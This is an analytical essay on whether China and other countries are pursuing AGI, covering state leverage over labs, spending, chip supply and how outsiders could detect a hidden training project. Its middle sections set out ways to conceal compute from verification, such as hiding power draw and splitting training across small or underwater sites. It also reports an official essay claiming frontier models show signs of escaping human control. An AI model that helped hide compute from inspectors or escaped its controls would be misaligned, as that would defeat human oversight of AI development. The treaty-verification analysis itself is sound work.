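The Chinese state has many ways to influence a private laboratory, but most are better for stopping work than for directing it. Chinese law requires companies to let party organisations operate inside them, and large technology companies generally have party committees. The committees give officials a channel for information and pressure, but they don't normally run a private company's research. The state also sometimes buys influence, as in 2021, when a state-backed investor took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained a seat on its board.

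The government has less financial control over some laboratories than others. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and Alibaba can pay for research from its own business, so neither depends on research grants. In the AI Plus document, the State Council promised more public funding, long-term investment and government purchasing. These will matter most to young companies that need cash or a first large customer.

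Licensing is a stronger power, but it covers products more than research. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow content rules, and many must also register their algorithms and pass a security assessment, which lets officials delay a chatbot's release. The rules don't apply to a model that a company develops and uses only internally, so a laboratory could get close to AGI without this kind of approval.

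Control over chips may become the Chinese government's most effective way to influence AI laboratories. The USCC bulletin reported in April 2026 that Chinese leaders had not pressed laboratories over training methods as they had over domestic hardware. If foreign chips become scarcer, an official who decides which laboratories get Huawei's chips could have more influence over research than any party committee.

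The military can benefit from private research without directing it. The 2017 plan promotes the transfer of technology between civilian and military projects, and a national intelligence law from the same year requires organisations to assist intelligence work. The army can also download an open-weight model without asking the developer. Finding DeepSeek's model in a military system would therefore show that the army considered it useful, but not that DeepSeek worked for the army or that either wanted AGI.

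### Chinese and American spending

The available figures show no Chinese spending on the scale of an all-out race. Chan reports that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, and Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together plan to spend $650 billion in 2026. Much of this money will go towards serving customers, so none of these figures is a budget for AGI.

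China also has a new $138 billion state venture capital fund, with embodied AI among its main targets. Even if the fund spent everything on AI in one year, that would be only about a fifth of what the four American companies plan to spend in 2026. The fund would cover less than two years of a national sprint, which Levin and Maas estimated in 2020 would cost $80 billion a year.

These comparisons leave out local subsidies, state bank loans and cheap electricity. Low spending may also reflect a shortage of chips more than a lack of ambition, because extra money can't buy chips that Chinese factories can't make. The figures are therefore evidence that China is not racing to build AGI now, but weaker evidence that it doesn't want to.

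### The Qiushi essay

In November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published a warning about advanced AI. The essay, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"; 青原, 2026), says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

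The translation again matters a little, because some Chinese readers understand 智能爆发 as a looser "burst" of intelligence, but both versions plainly refer to human survival. Qiushi's website repeated the passage word for word 11 days later, in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), so the editors evidently didn't regard it as a mistake.

The essay is good evidence that people close to the party leadership take very powerful AI seriously. This weakens the idea that Beijing regards AGI as a Californian fantasy, but it doesn't show what Beijing wants to do about it. 青原 calls for safety red lines, early warning systems and permanent human control, and suggests starting international cooperation with less sensitive subjects such as disaster relief. The essay also attacks export controls and doesn't call for a slowdown. The government could have approved it whether it planned to race or wanted a treaty.

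Other official publications contain a more cautious view. People's Daily (2026), the party's main newspaper, printed an interview in which the AI researcher Zeng Yi said it was better to slow down slightly than to rush into catastrophe. Chinese policymakers have also been preparing for AI that escapes human control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, reports that Beijing warned in an AI safety framework that AI development may accelerate itself. Some readers treat the Qiushi essay as the journal's own opinion. A change in regulations or spending would be firmer evidence of a new policy.

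### Signs of a central project

A government that began a central AGI project would probably have to change how laboratories use money, chips and people. Some of those changes would be hard to hide:

| Possible sign | Public evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A date or budget for AGI in a national plan | None known; the Five-Year Plan mentions only exploring paths |
| One organisation in charge of the main laboratories | None known |
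| Companies' chips pooled for one training run | None known; AI Plus includes national coordination of computing power |
| Leading researchers gathered in one programme | None known; authorities have discouraged travel to the United States |
| An end to open weights | No; Premier Li Qiang promised support for open-source AI in March |
| A state-led effort to overcome technical barriers at great cost | Yes for chips, but not for AGI |

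Chinese companies' release of open-weight models is probably the best evidence against a central AGI project. If Beijing believed that the first country to build AGI would dominate the others, it would have a strong reason to stop its companies from giving good models to foreigners. Analysts would notice such a change within weeks. A secret budget could stay hidden for much longer, so the lack of one in public documents is weaker evidence.

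A Chinese AGI project might resemble the country's chip programme more than the Manhattan Project. Huawei coordinates a network of chip factories and equipment makers with government support, and one company could play a similar role in an AGI project. The early signs might then be shared data centres, unusual transfers of staff or several companies training on one company's system, without any new government laboratory.

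On this evidence, Beijing's main aims are AI adoption and self-sufficiency, with AGI as a research option. Several Chinese companies already pass the strict aim test because they name AGI as a goal and do work that fits it. The government passes only the loose test, through its support for models, chips and robots.

### How much intent should count

The government's intentions are a poor guide to whether Chinese companies will keep improving their models, because the companies want to win customers whatever the government prefers. The coding agents that save them money could also speed up AI research.

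Intent matters much more for how quickly China could concentrate its resources. Ten equal Chinese developers would each need about two and a half years for a training run of 1.5×10^27 operations, because most of their chips would be busy with other work. A central project with half the national stock of chips could finish the run in about six weeks at perfect efficiency. The chips would fall short of that because they differ in design and are spread across many sites, but even at a fifth of that efficiency, the run would take less than eight months.

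The government's aims would also affect an international agreement. If Beijing mainly wants AI for factories and public services, a limit on the largest training runs might barely affect its plans. If it plans to take over its companies' work once AGI is close, it has more reason to resist inspections or keep a way out of the agreement. Intent therefore matters a lot to an official negotiating a pause. A hospital protecting itself against AI-assisted hacking can largely ignore it, since a commercial model could do as much damage as one built on government orders.

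## Looking for programmes that stay hidden

China has no known central AGI project, but a secret one would not appear in the plans and budgets that analysts read. It would still need chips, electricity, cooling, staff and money, and an outsider might notice any of these. The chance of noticing depends mostly on the project's size and whether the host government helps with the search.

### The power and heat of 100,000 chips

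Suppose a secret project has 100,000 Nvidia H100s, about 5% of China's computing power at the end of 2025. Nvidia rates a server with eight H100s at 10.2 kilowatts, so the servers would need about 130 megawatts, the figure that Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also give. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, makes two corrections. Real jobs draw about 80% of the rated power, and cooling adds between 30% and 110%:

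- with 30% for cooling: 100,000 × (10.2 ÷ 8) kW × 0.8 × 1.3 ≈ 133 megawatts
- with 60% for cooling: 100,000 × (10.2 ÷ 8) kW × 0.8 × 1.6 ≈ 163 megawatts

Parshall uses 60%, but large data centres usually cool more efficiently than small ones, so 150 megawatts is a reasonable round figure. About 125,000 American homes use that much.

Only about 50 industrial sites in the United States, excluding data centres and cryptocurrency mines, use an average of 150 megawatts or more. They include refineries, steel mills, metal smelters and chip factories, and officials keep detailed records on all of them. A new site using that much power with no obvious product would stand out.

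The project could try to hide its electricity use by drawing power through a factory's meter. Parshall assumes that a hidden load would be noticeable if it exceeded a fifth of the factory's own load, so the factory would need to use at least 750 megawatts. The project could also generate its own power. Scher and Thiergart point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a state could run a site of this size without the public grid.

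Heat is harder to hide, because chips turn almost all their electricity into it. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, treat cooling equipment as the main feature that distinguishes a data centre from other buildings in satellite images. It becomes less distinctive as the site shrinks:

| H100-equivalents | Cooling equipment | Chance of spotting it from a satellite |
|---|---|---|
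| 100,000 | Very large cooling plant | High, unless the builder hides it |
| 10,000 | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on so small a building | Good, unless the builder hides it |
| 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Low |
| 100 | Ordinary air-conditioning units; the site fits in a 12-metre container | Almost none |

The evidence for the boundary at 10,000 chips, or about 10 megawatts, is weak. In one sample, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones, of which there were only four. Intelligence agencies may do better with sharper images.

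A government could put the site underground or under the sea. Scher and Thiergart warn that methods for finding underground sites may not distinguish a data centre from other construction. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a state could run 100,000 chips under water, though repairs would be extremely difficult. Heat would probably reveal the chips only in very shallow or calm water. Analysts would have a better chance of detecting the site during construction, when they could watch the few factories that make suitable pressure vessels and the ships that lay power cables.

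An all-out national project would be much easier to find. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* considers an American site of 7.4 gigawatts, which is nearly 50 times as much power.

### Chips, money and people

Chip records can show that chips are missing but not where they went. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to their owners, but located the buildings for only 15% of the total. They expect that analysts could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. That is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, ten times the size of the project in this example.

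Another check compares the chips a country has acquired with the chips its known AI work requires. ChinaTalk published independent estimates of both for China, and each came to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The match is some evidence against a very large hidden stock. But a hidden stock of 100,000 chips would be less than 4% of the total, well within the error of either estimate. The estimate of required chips included a total of only 45,000 for government surveillance, military-related work and industrial systems. Its author had least confidence in that number because military AI leaves essentially no public trace.

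US officials have also hidden tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers. A tracker that turns up in China is strong evidence of smuggling. But BetaNews' *The US sneaks trackers into AI chips to thwart shipments to China* reports that buyers search shipments and remove trackers, so a tracker that stops transmitting shows little.

Spending is a weak sign at this scale. At $25,000 each, 100,000 H100s would cost $2.5 billion, less than 2% of China's new state venture fund, and a government could easily hide that in a larger budget. The Chinese army publishes many of its purchases. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of AI-related procurement documents from a three-year period. An unusual order in such records might be a useful lead, but the army decides which purchases to publish.

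The project would also need people besides its researchers. Parshall estimates that every 16 chips need about one hands-on repair a year, so technicians would have to make about 17 repairs a day. Electricians and suppliers would also know about the site.

Researchers sometimes give a secret project away when they stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. This sign is much less reliable for AI, because ordinary commercial secrecy looks the same. It would be more convincing if researchers from several rival laboratories stopped publishing at the same time and moved to the same city. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for enforcing AI agreements, and only two included monitoring where researchers work.

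Human sources can reveal what a building is for, which a satellite image rarely can. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) treat satellite images as a supplement and count whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence among their six main layers of verification. However, they consider the effectiveness of these three layers unclear, partly because it depends on how loyal staff are and how well they lie. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, argues that AI will make human sources more important by flooding other channels with noise and disinformation.

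AI could also make leaks less likely. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* notes that the risk of a leak rises with the number of people who know about a project. A laboratory whose AI agents did most of the research could keep that number small.

### A project spread across many sites

A developer can train a model at many small data centres instead of one conspicuous one. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a while, and then the sites exchange their updates. Parshall asked whether an inspector could find sites with only 16 H100s. Each site would draw about 26 kilowatts, about as much as 20 American homes.

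A site like this is easy to find if it has its own meter, because it runs day and night, while most businesses use far less power after closing time. Of 796 measured buildings with an average load above 50 kilowatts, only six had a nearly constant load. Utilities have also found hidden loads of this size. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing power at sites that each used an estimated 20 to 40 kilowatts, and the utility cut the theft by more than 80% after comparing readings from different points on its network.

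If the chips share a meter with a much larger business, the power data may show nothing, so inspectors have to visit sites at random. The chance that they miss every hidden site is

(1 − share of possible hosts inspected)^(number of hidden sites)

Parshall calculates that a training run of 10^26 operations over two years would need about 131 sites, and that about 235,000 American businesses could host one. Inspectors who visited 2.3% of those businesses in that time would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one site. This would take about 2,650 inspections a year, while the US workplace-safety agency carries out about 30,000. A run a tenth as large would need only 13 sites, and inspectors would need to carry out about 24,000 inspections a year to have the same chance of finding one.

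These figures assume that an inspector always recognises a hidden cluster and that the meter readings are genuine. A government looking for lawbreakers at home can reasonably assume both, but an American analyst looking for a Chinese state project could assume neither, because Beijing could falsify the readings and refuse inspections.

The two-year schedule also makes hiding easier than it would be in a race. Parshall estimates that, at the current rate of progress, a training run longer than about four and a half months isn't worth starting, because a run started later with better chips and methods would overtake it. On the same assumptions, finishing 10^26 operations in that time would take about 10,700 chips and 17 megawatts. A programme that has to keep up with the frontier therefore needs either a site large enough for satellites to find or hundreds of small ones. If an agreement slowed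 the leading programmes, one that broke the agreement could use fewer chips over a longer time.

Commercial data centres offer much better cover, because heavy power use is normal there. According to Hanso's *More Than Meets the AI* (2025), China has been building a national computing network with eight hubs and ten large clusters of data centres. The government could reserve 100,000 chips at existing sites without changing anything visible from above. Parshall cites research by Kimpson and colleagues showing that a meter at a data centre can distinguish training from serving users by the rhythm of the power use. But a foreign analyst would need access to the meter, and would still not know whether the training was for a secret project or an ordinary customer. A sudden shortage of chips to rent might be a better clue.

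### Where the published studies disagree

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that analysts could find most sites with 10,000 or more chips if nobody tried to hide them. If a government did try, analysts could not rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though Koopmanschap and Barten think sites near the upper end would be difficult to conceal. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reaches a more confident conclusion, that it is "highly unlikely" anyone could keep a distributed project secret under MIRI's proposed treaty.

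AI Futures Project estimates that if China began diverting chips a year before an agreement, it could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The published estimate, quoted in a comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, is an 80% interval that assumes a competent Chinese effort and competent American monitoring. That range would be 22,000 to 310,000 H100-equivalents of the world's stock at the end of 2025.

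Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about cooperation. MIRI assumes a treaty with inspections, while AI Futures Project estimates what a country could hide before a treaty began. The same difference explains why *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports that the two governments could trace 98.5% of chips, whereas Epoch AI traced 78% to their owners from public information. With an agreement, investigators could use chipmakers' customer records.

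The essay also reports that a project with the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That depends on the agreement both controlling chips and slowing the spread of better algorithms. If the hidden project could use every new method, it might need much less time.

Other researchers disagree about whether monitoring will improve. Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think governments could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. An essay in War on the Rocks objects that each extra check may expose valuable secrets, while limiting the checks leaves room for doubt.

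These doubts matter most for proposals to deter a dangerous project by threatening to sabotage it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that such threats require countries to observe each other's progress, and that this is harder than supporters admit. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* adds that nobody has defined clear limits that outsiders could monitor. Hendrycks and Khoja's reply, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), defends the approach. Barnett and Scher think countries can probably observe one another's projects fairly well while training needs many thousands of chips, but that this could change.

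None of these studies has tested its methods against a state that was hiding a large AI project. Nuclear inspectors have a longer record to judge by. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) cites International Atomic Energy Agency assessments that put the chance of detection at about 90%.

### Four mistakes about secret weapons

**The German bomb.** Allied scientists feared a German atomic bomb because Germany had discovered nuclear fission and still had some of the world's best physicists. But the German army decided in 1942 that a bomb would come too late for the war, and the work stayed small. In November 1944 an Allied intelligence team called Alsos captured physicists' papers in Strasbourg, and its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Germany's scientific talent was a poor guide to its progress, because it never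 built the factories a bomb required. For AI, the equivalent mistake would be inferring a secret programme from the presence of brilliant researchers, without evidence of the chips it would need.

In July 1949 the CIA estimated that the earliest the Soviet Union could have a bomb was mid-1950, and that the most probable date was mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one on August 29. American aircraft picked up radioactive debris within days, but a CIA memorandum of September 20 still gave the old dates. Soviet scientists had received detailed designs from spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* recounts that they could also read the Smyth Report, an official account of the American project that Washington released five days after the bombing of Hiroshima. A forecast of a follower's progress should therefore account for what the follower can steal or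 read.

In August 1958 a US National Intelligence Estimate judged that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles within two or three years of deploying its first. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the supposed "missile gap" in 1960. By September 1961, after reconnaissance satellites had photographed much of the territory where the missiles might be, the estimate was only 10 to 25 launchers. Politicians had treated a forecast of what the Soviet Union could build as evidence of what it was building. Similarly, China's two million H100-equivalents are many times what a secret cluster of 100,000 chips would need, but that doesn't show that one exists.

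Inspectors visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites before the 1991 Gulf War and missed a large secret programme, which they uncovered after the war. In October 2002 American intelligence made the opposite error, stating that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Investigators found no stockpiles after the 2003 invasion. A presidential commission reported in 2005 that analysts had explained away the missing evidence as Iraqi deception. Analysts should decide before a search what result would count against their theory.

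### Imagined races and real surprises

A government that wrongly believes it is in a close race can take risks it would otherwise avoid, and can continue the work after learning it was wrong. The Manhattan Project continued after the Alsos mission had removed the fear of a German bomb, and tested its first bomb eight months later. The physicist Joseph Rotblat was a rare exception, leaving Los Alamos once it was clear that Germany had no bomb.

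Baker and colleagues describe something similar in AI. American lobbyists argued that strict safety rules would let China take the lead, while Chinese discussions treated a failure to develop AI as the greatest threat to security. Both governments then appeared to back away from stronger proposals. Either could cite the other's retreat as proof of a race, even if neither had a secret project.

Lohn (2026), testifying to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, warned Americans not to assume that China shares their fixation on having the best model. China blocks American AI services, and when Lohn testified, it had not bought the advanced chips that Washington had recently cleared for sale.

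The opposite worry is that a rival will cross an important threshold before anyone notices. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* questions the common assumption that great powers will know how far their competitors have progressed. A nuclear test produces debris that an aircraft can collect, but a laboratory could train a much better model and use it internally without leaving comparable evidence.

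The two worries support different precautions. Better intelligence and stronger protection for model weights are useful whether or not a secret rival exists. Skipping safety tests helps only if a rival is close enough to benefit from the delay that testing causes, so a government should want much better evidence of such a rival before skipping them.

### When a search finds nothing

An empty search should lower an analyst's estimate that a secret project exists, by an amount that depends on how likely the search was to find one. Suppose an analyst initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a country has a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips:

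| Chance that the search would find the cluster | Chance that it exists after an empty search |
|---|---|
| 10% | 18% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 90% | 2% |

For the middle row, the chance that the cluster exists and the search misses it is 20% × 50%, or 10%. The chance that there is no cluster is 80%. Dividing 10% by the 90% total gives 11%.

Several searches are better than one if they can fail for different reasons. If three independent searches, each with a 50% chance of detecting a hidden programme, all found nothing, the 20% would fall to 3%. Satellite and aerial photographs aren't independent, because both could miss an underground site.

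Some writers don't count a failed search as evidence against a hidden programme. *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* speculates that a huge military complex near Beijing could house an AGI data centre. It acknowledges that there is no public evidence of large computing facilities there, but says China would conceal them. That is possible, but it doesn't support the theory, because a site with no data centre would look the same.

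An analyst should also state what the search could have found. Satellite searches can show that a new, unconcealed site with 100,000 chips is unlikely, but they provide little evidence about 10,000 chips scattered among ordinary businesses or 100,000 inside known data centres. The analyst can then estimate what a programme could do in the cases the search can't rule out. With 10,000 H100s, a programme would need almost five months for a run of 10^26 operations if it trained with 8-bit numbers, as Parshall assumes. A run of 1.5×10^27 would take about six years. A programme of that size could build a good model in secret, but it could not keep up with the largest training runs unless it had far better methods or stole the results.

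## Candidates other than China

Poleg calculates from Epoch AI's database, in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, that the United States and China account for nearly all the computing power used to train frontier models. Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a summary of a talk on Artificial Analysis's index, mentions France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) as the next most notable contributors. None of them is likely to build AGI first, but one of them, or a group of them, might follow closely enough to matter.

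The means test depends on how much compute a programme needs. If training a model like Fable 5 takes 3×10^26 operations, as one commenter guessed, a programme needs about 24,000 H100-equivalents for a year. If customers and experiments use three quarters of its chips, it needs about 95,000 in total. A country passes the strict version of the test if its programmes control enough chips at home, and the loose version if they could rent enough. Renting 24,000 H100s for a year at $2 per chip-hour costs about $420 million, so the loose version mainly excludes countries without an experienced team.

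### France and Mistral

France has the strongest model made outside the United States and China, Mistral's Large 4, according to *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026). *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the Paris company trained it for about two months on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres. If each chip equals about two and a half H100s, the run used roughly 2×10^25 operations. The same chips would need more than two years for a run of 3×10^26 operations.

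Artificial Analysis gave a preview of Mistral's Large 4 a score of 38 in early October, then changed its index and gave the finished version 26 a few weeks later. The model had not got worse, as Mistral had trained it for three more weeks, which raised its score on a test of command-line work from 28% to 41%. Raschka (2026) warns that a difference between scores from two editions of the index may reflect the tests as well as the models.

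Large 4 is competitive at coding. Mistral reports that the model scored 19.7% on a private test of code quality, ahead of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 at 17.8% and Kimi K3 at 17.3%. On the general index, however, it was behind models from four Chinese companies, including Moonshot, which makes K3. K3 matched an American model from February 5. If Large 4 is no better than K3 overall, it was almost nine months behind when Mistral published its weights on October 29. That would be within the six to 12 months that Negele and colleagues gave for European companies in 2025.

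Mistral's best cyber result came from Large 4, which scored 82%, the highest of any model, on a test that involves reproducing and patching a real software flaw. Maier (2026), in *Le Chonk on the Scales*, points out that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused the task, so the ranking partly reflects models' willingness to attempt it.

Mistral's aim is also ambiguous. Its *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* says that the question was once who would build the most powerful model and is now who controls AI. *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company is selling Large 4 to businesses worried about losing access to closed models. Yet in October Mistral promised to build "the world's most capable models". Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told The New York Times in 2024 that he did not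 believe in AGI. On this evidence, Mistral passes only the loose aim test.

Money could quickly improve Mistral's position. In September 2026 it raised €3 billion in a round led by Samsung, enough to buy about 140,000 H100s if it spent everything on chips. Those chips could complete a training run of 1.5×10^27 operations in ten months, but that would leave nothing for staff, power or customers. Mistral passes all the loose tests and none of the strict ones, as does the invented company Tarn.

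### South Korea

South Korea's government is running a contest to develop a national AI model. In August 2026 it cut the field to teams led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage, dropping the start-up Motif despite its strong results on global benchmarks (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). The government will choose two finalists in early 2027 and also plans to support a top-tier model, according to a Korean news report (박, 2026, *업스테이지·LG·SKT, '독파모' 최종 단계 진출…내년 초 2개팀 선정*).

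The marking scheme suggests that officials value originality and public usefulness as well as raw capability. Benchmarks counted for 40 marks out of 100, outside experts for 35 and users for 25 (서, 2026, *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*). Motif had the best result on the Artificial Analysis benchmarks, with 11.9 marks out of 25 against an average of 9.5. The benchmarks run by a Korean agency hardly separated the four teams, which averaged 13.05 out of 15, with a top mark of 13.4.

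The companies are more ambitious. LG AI Research wants to match or beat frontier models of the same size, and SK Telecom's latest model has 688 billion parameters, up from 519 billion, according to 안 and 서 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것*. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), using Epoch AI's data, counts nine notable South Korean language models in 2025, compared with 104 for the United States, 62 for China, six for Europe and two for Britain. Counting models favours countries with many developers, though, and Downing's ranking implies that no South Korean model was as good as Large 4 in October.

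Chips are South Korea's main strength. In October 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply more than 260,000 of its advanced chips to the government and several large companies over the following years. These equal about 650,000 H100s, a third of what China had at the end of 2025. Many will run factories and commercial services, but the government's planned 50,000 could finish a run of 3×10^26 operations in about ten weeks. South Korean companies also make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, which gives the United States a reason to keep supplying Nvidia's chips. Of these countries, South Korea has the best chance of passing the strict means test by the end of 2028.

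### The claim about Japanese models

In June 2026 officials told Axios that Japanese models, like Chinese ones, had advanced faster than intelligence agencies expected. The article names only one Japanese model, Fugu Ultra, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI.

Fugu is a language model designed mainly to manage other models. It either answers a request itself or divides the work among a pool of models, then checks and combines their answers. The pool relies on other developers' models, including American ones. Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu* claims that Fugu Ultra matches Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos Preview, neither of which is in the pool. Sakana used Anthropic's scores for those two models and did not test them itself.

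A system that manages several models can outperform each of them. If three models each solve 60% of a set of tasks and their failures are independent, a system that tried all three and picked a correct answer whenever there was one would solve about 94%. The real gain is smaller because models tend to fail on the same hard tasks and no checker is perfect, but Sakana's claim is plausible.

Fugu doesn't show that Japan can train a frontier model. If American companies withdrew their models, Fugu could switch to others, as The Decoder notes, but it would then depend mostly on Chinese open-weight models. The officials may have had another model in mind, possibly an unreleased one. But among models that outsiders have tested, Mistral's was the best from outside the United States and China four months later. The claim is reasonable as a warning about who can use near-frontier AI, which was the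 Five Eyes' concern, but misleading as an estimate of Japan's ability to build it.

Chatham House describes Japan's strategy as hedging. Japan uses Nvidia chips and American cloud companies, works with domestic firms such as SoftBank, and pays for Japanese-language models for government services. Its public AI supercomputer, ABCI 3.0, has about 6,100 Nvidia H200s, which would take almost four years to complete a training run of 3×10^26 operations. Japan could afford far more computing power, so it passes the loose means test if its engineers can manage a run much larger than any they are known to have completed.

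### Britain without Google

If Google DeepMind counts as British, Britain easily passes the closeness and aim tests. Without it, Britain has no general model near the frontier. Its largest public AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly as powerful as an H100. Epoch AI estimates that in the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped enough of the AI chips it makes with Google to equal two million H100s.

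Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for more than $500 million. Chatham House considers the sale a major strategic loss for Britain and wants governments to have the power to block such purchases. That judgement doesn't account for the chips Google supplied. An independent DeepMind would have needed tens of billions of pounds for its own, and might have had to sell later or fall behind.

Britain's authority over DeepMind's London offices would not give it access to Google's chips, and staff could move abroad. Britain's main advantage is the number of people in London who have worked on frontier models. Some have already left to start companies, including David Silver, who led much of DeepMind's work on reinforcement learning. He founded Ineffable Intelligence in London and raised over $1 billion in 2026 to pursue superintelligence. Much of the money is American, so this company could also end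 up with ownership split between Britain and the United States.

### The Gulf's borrowed clusters

The UAE has the opposite problem, because it hosts chips that others control. It was the first foreign partner in Stargate, the American data-centre programme led by OpenAI. Chatham House describes this as a deliberate bargain in which Abu Dhabi offered capital and energy, and gave up full technological independence, in exchange for privileged access to American AI. OpenAI's planned cluster there would draw one gigawatt, enough to power roughly 670,000 H100s.

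In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed two Gulf companies, G42 in Abu Dhabi and Humain in Saudi Arabia, to each buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s. If all the chips arrived, each company would have almost 90,000 H100-equivalents and could complete a training run of 3×10^26 operations in under four months. The approvals require both companies to meet American security and reporting rules, so Washington could withhold later shipments.

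A host government could also seize American chips on its territory. At the repair rate Parshall estimates, most of the chips would keep working long enough for a large training run, even without spare parts. But the owner could lock its software and delete its models before leaving. A Gulf state might get one good model through seizure, but it could not expect to buy the next generation of chips, which it would need to train a successor.

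The Gulf states are more limited by talent. The UAE has trained large models of its own, including the Falcon series. But K2 Think, a reasoning model that an Abu Dhabi university announced in 2025 as a national achievement, was built on an Alibaba model. Saudi Arabia's best-known model, ALLaM, focuses on Arabic. War is also a risk, and Epoch AI warned in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

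### Smaller programmes

Canada has a C$2 billion plan for domestic computing. It is also home to Cohere, which sells models to businesses and does not present AGI as its main goal. Many of the field's leading researchers trained in Canada, but most of the money and chips are in the United States.

Israel's position depends on how an analyst counts Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever started in 2024 with offices in Tel Aviv and California. By 2025 the company had raised about $3 billion. Its only stated goal is safe superintelligence, so it passes the strict aim test, but it has not released a model that outsiders can evaluate.

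India's government offers researchers and start-ups subsidised access to about 38,000 chips. The chips are of several types, and many users share them. If they were all H100s in one place, they could finish the run in under eight months. In February 2026 the Bangalore company Sarvam released a model with 105 billion parameters, built mainly for Indian languages.

Russia's largest bank, Sberbank, develops the GigaChat models and published one with about 700 billion parameters in late 2025. Sanctions prevent Russia from legally buying advanced American chips, and many of its AI researchers left after the invasion of Ukraine. Russia could still become dangerous by using or stealing other countries' models.

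In the table, a company's result counts for its country, and the last column assumes that chip deliveries continue.

| Country | Model or developer | Home chips (H100-equivalents) | Money | Goal | Passes now | Could add by end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Mistral Large 4 | 10,000 in latest run | €3 billion round | Control over AI | Loose closeness, means and aim | Strict means |
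| South Korea | A.X K2, K-EXAONE | 650,000 on order | State contest plus company funds | Match frontier models | Loose means and aim | Strict means, loose closeness |
| Japan | Sakana Fugu | 6,100 in ABCI 3.0 | Large corporate funds | Flexibility | Loose aim | Loose means |
| UK, without DeepMind | Ineffable Intelligence | 5,400 in Isambard-AI | Over $1 billion | Superintelligence (company) | Strict aim, loose means | Loose closeness |
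| UAE | Falcon, K2 | Up to 90,000 approved | State wealth | Access and influence | Loose means and aim | Loose closeness |
| Saudi Arabia | ALLaM | Up to 90,000 approved | State wealth | AI industry | Loose aim | Loose means |
| Canada | Cohere | No large cluster of its own | C$2 billion plan | Business AI | Loose aim | Loose means |
| Israel | Safe Superintelligence | Mostly rented | $3 billion, shared with US | Superintelligence (company) | Strict aim, loose means | Closeness, if it releases a model |
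| India | Sarvam | 38,000 mixed chips | Subsidised access | Indian-language AI | Loose aim | Loose means |
| Russia | GigaChat | Few advanced chips | State bank | Domestic AI | Loose aim | None likely |

No country in the table passes all three strict tests, and none is likely to by the end of 2028.

### A joint programme

In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, a 2025 memo published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues propose that such countries combine their efforts. The economic argument is that training a model costs the same however many people later use it, so ten countries that each train their own pay ten times for something they could share. The cost of running the model does grow with the number of users, but each country can pay for its own users.

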